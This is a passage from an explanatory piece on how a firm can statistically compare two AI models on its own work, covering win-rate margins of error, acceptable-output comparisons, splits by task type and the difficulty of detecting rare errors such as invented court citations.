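X's true win rate on the firm's work could therefore be anywhere from about 46% to 74%. X did better in the trial, but the two models could easily be equal. If 20 of the comparisons were ties, only 30 would remain, and the margin of error would grow to about 18 points.

If X won at least 33 of 50 comparisons, that would be fairly convincing evidence that it is better, because two equally good models would produce a result that lopsided, in either direction, only about 3% of the time. X would reach 33 wins in about 94% of such trials if its true win rate were 75%, but in only about 24% if it were 60%.

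A trial this small can't confirm the gaps at the top of Arena's text ranking, where the first-place model should beat the 15th in about 55% of battles. The firm doesn't need it to, because if the finalists are that close on the firm's own work, it loses little by choosing the cheaper one.

The acceptable and unacceptable marks are often more useful than the preferences. Suppose X produces acceptable outputs on 45 of 50 jobs and Y on 35. Both succeed on 32 jobs, both fail on 2, X alone succeeds on 13, and Y alone succeeds on 3. Only the 16 jobs with different results help compare the models. If the models were equally reliable, a split at least as uneven as 13 to 3 would happen about 2% of the time. The firm would have good evidence for X and would also know that roughly one in ten of X's outputs needs to be discarded or substantially repaired.

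The results may differ by type of work. X might be better at contracts and Y at spreadsheets, although with 25 jobs of each kind the margin of error would be about 20 points. A firm that suspects such a difference can test more jobs of each kind and buy both models if the difference persists. In the survey by Awan and colleagues, 82% of users already worked with at least two AI platforms.

Keeping the 50 briefs private lets the firm reuse them when a new model appears. The firm should add some recent jobs each time, since the work changes.

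Rare but serious errors are the hardest to measure with 50 jobs. Even if X never invents a court decision in the trial, it could still do so in as many as about 6% of memos, because a model with that error rate would produce 50 memos without an invented decision about 5% of the time. At that rate, about 12 of the 200 memos a firm files each year would contain an invented decision, so its lawyers would still have to look up every citation.
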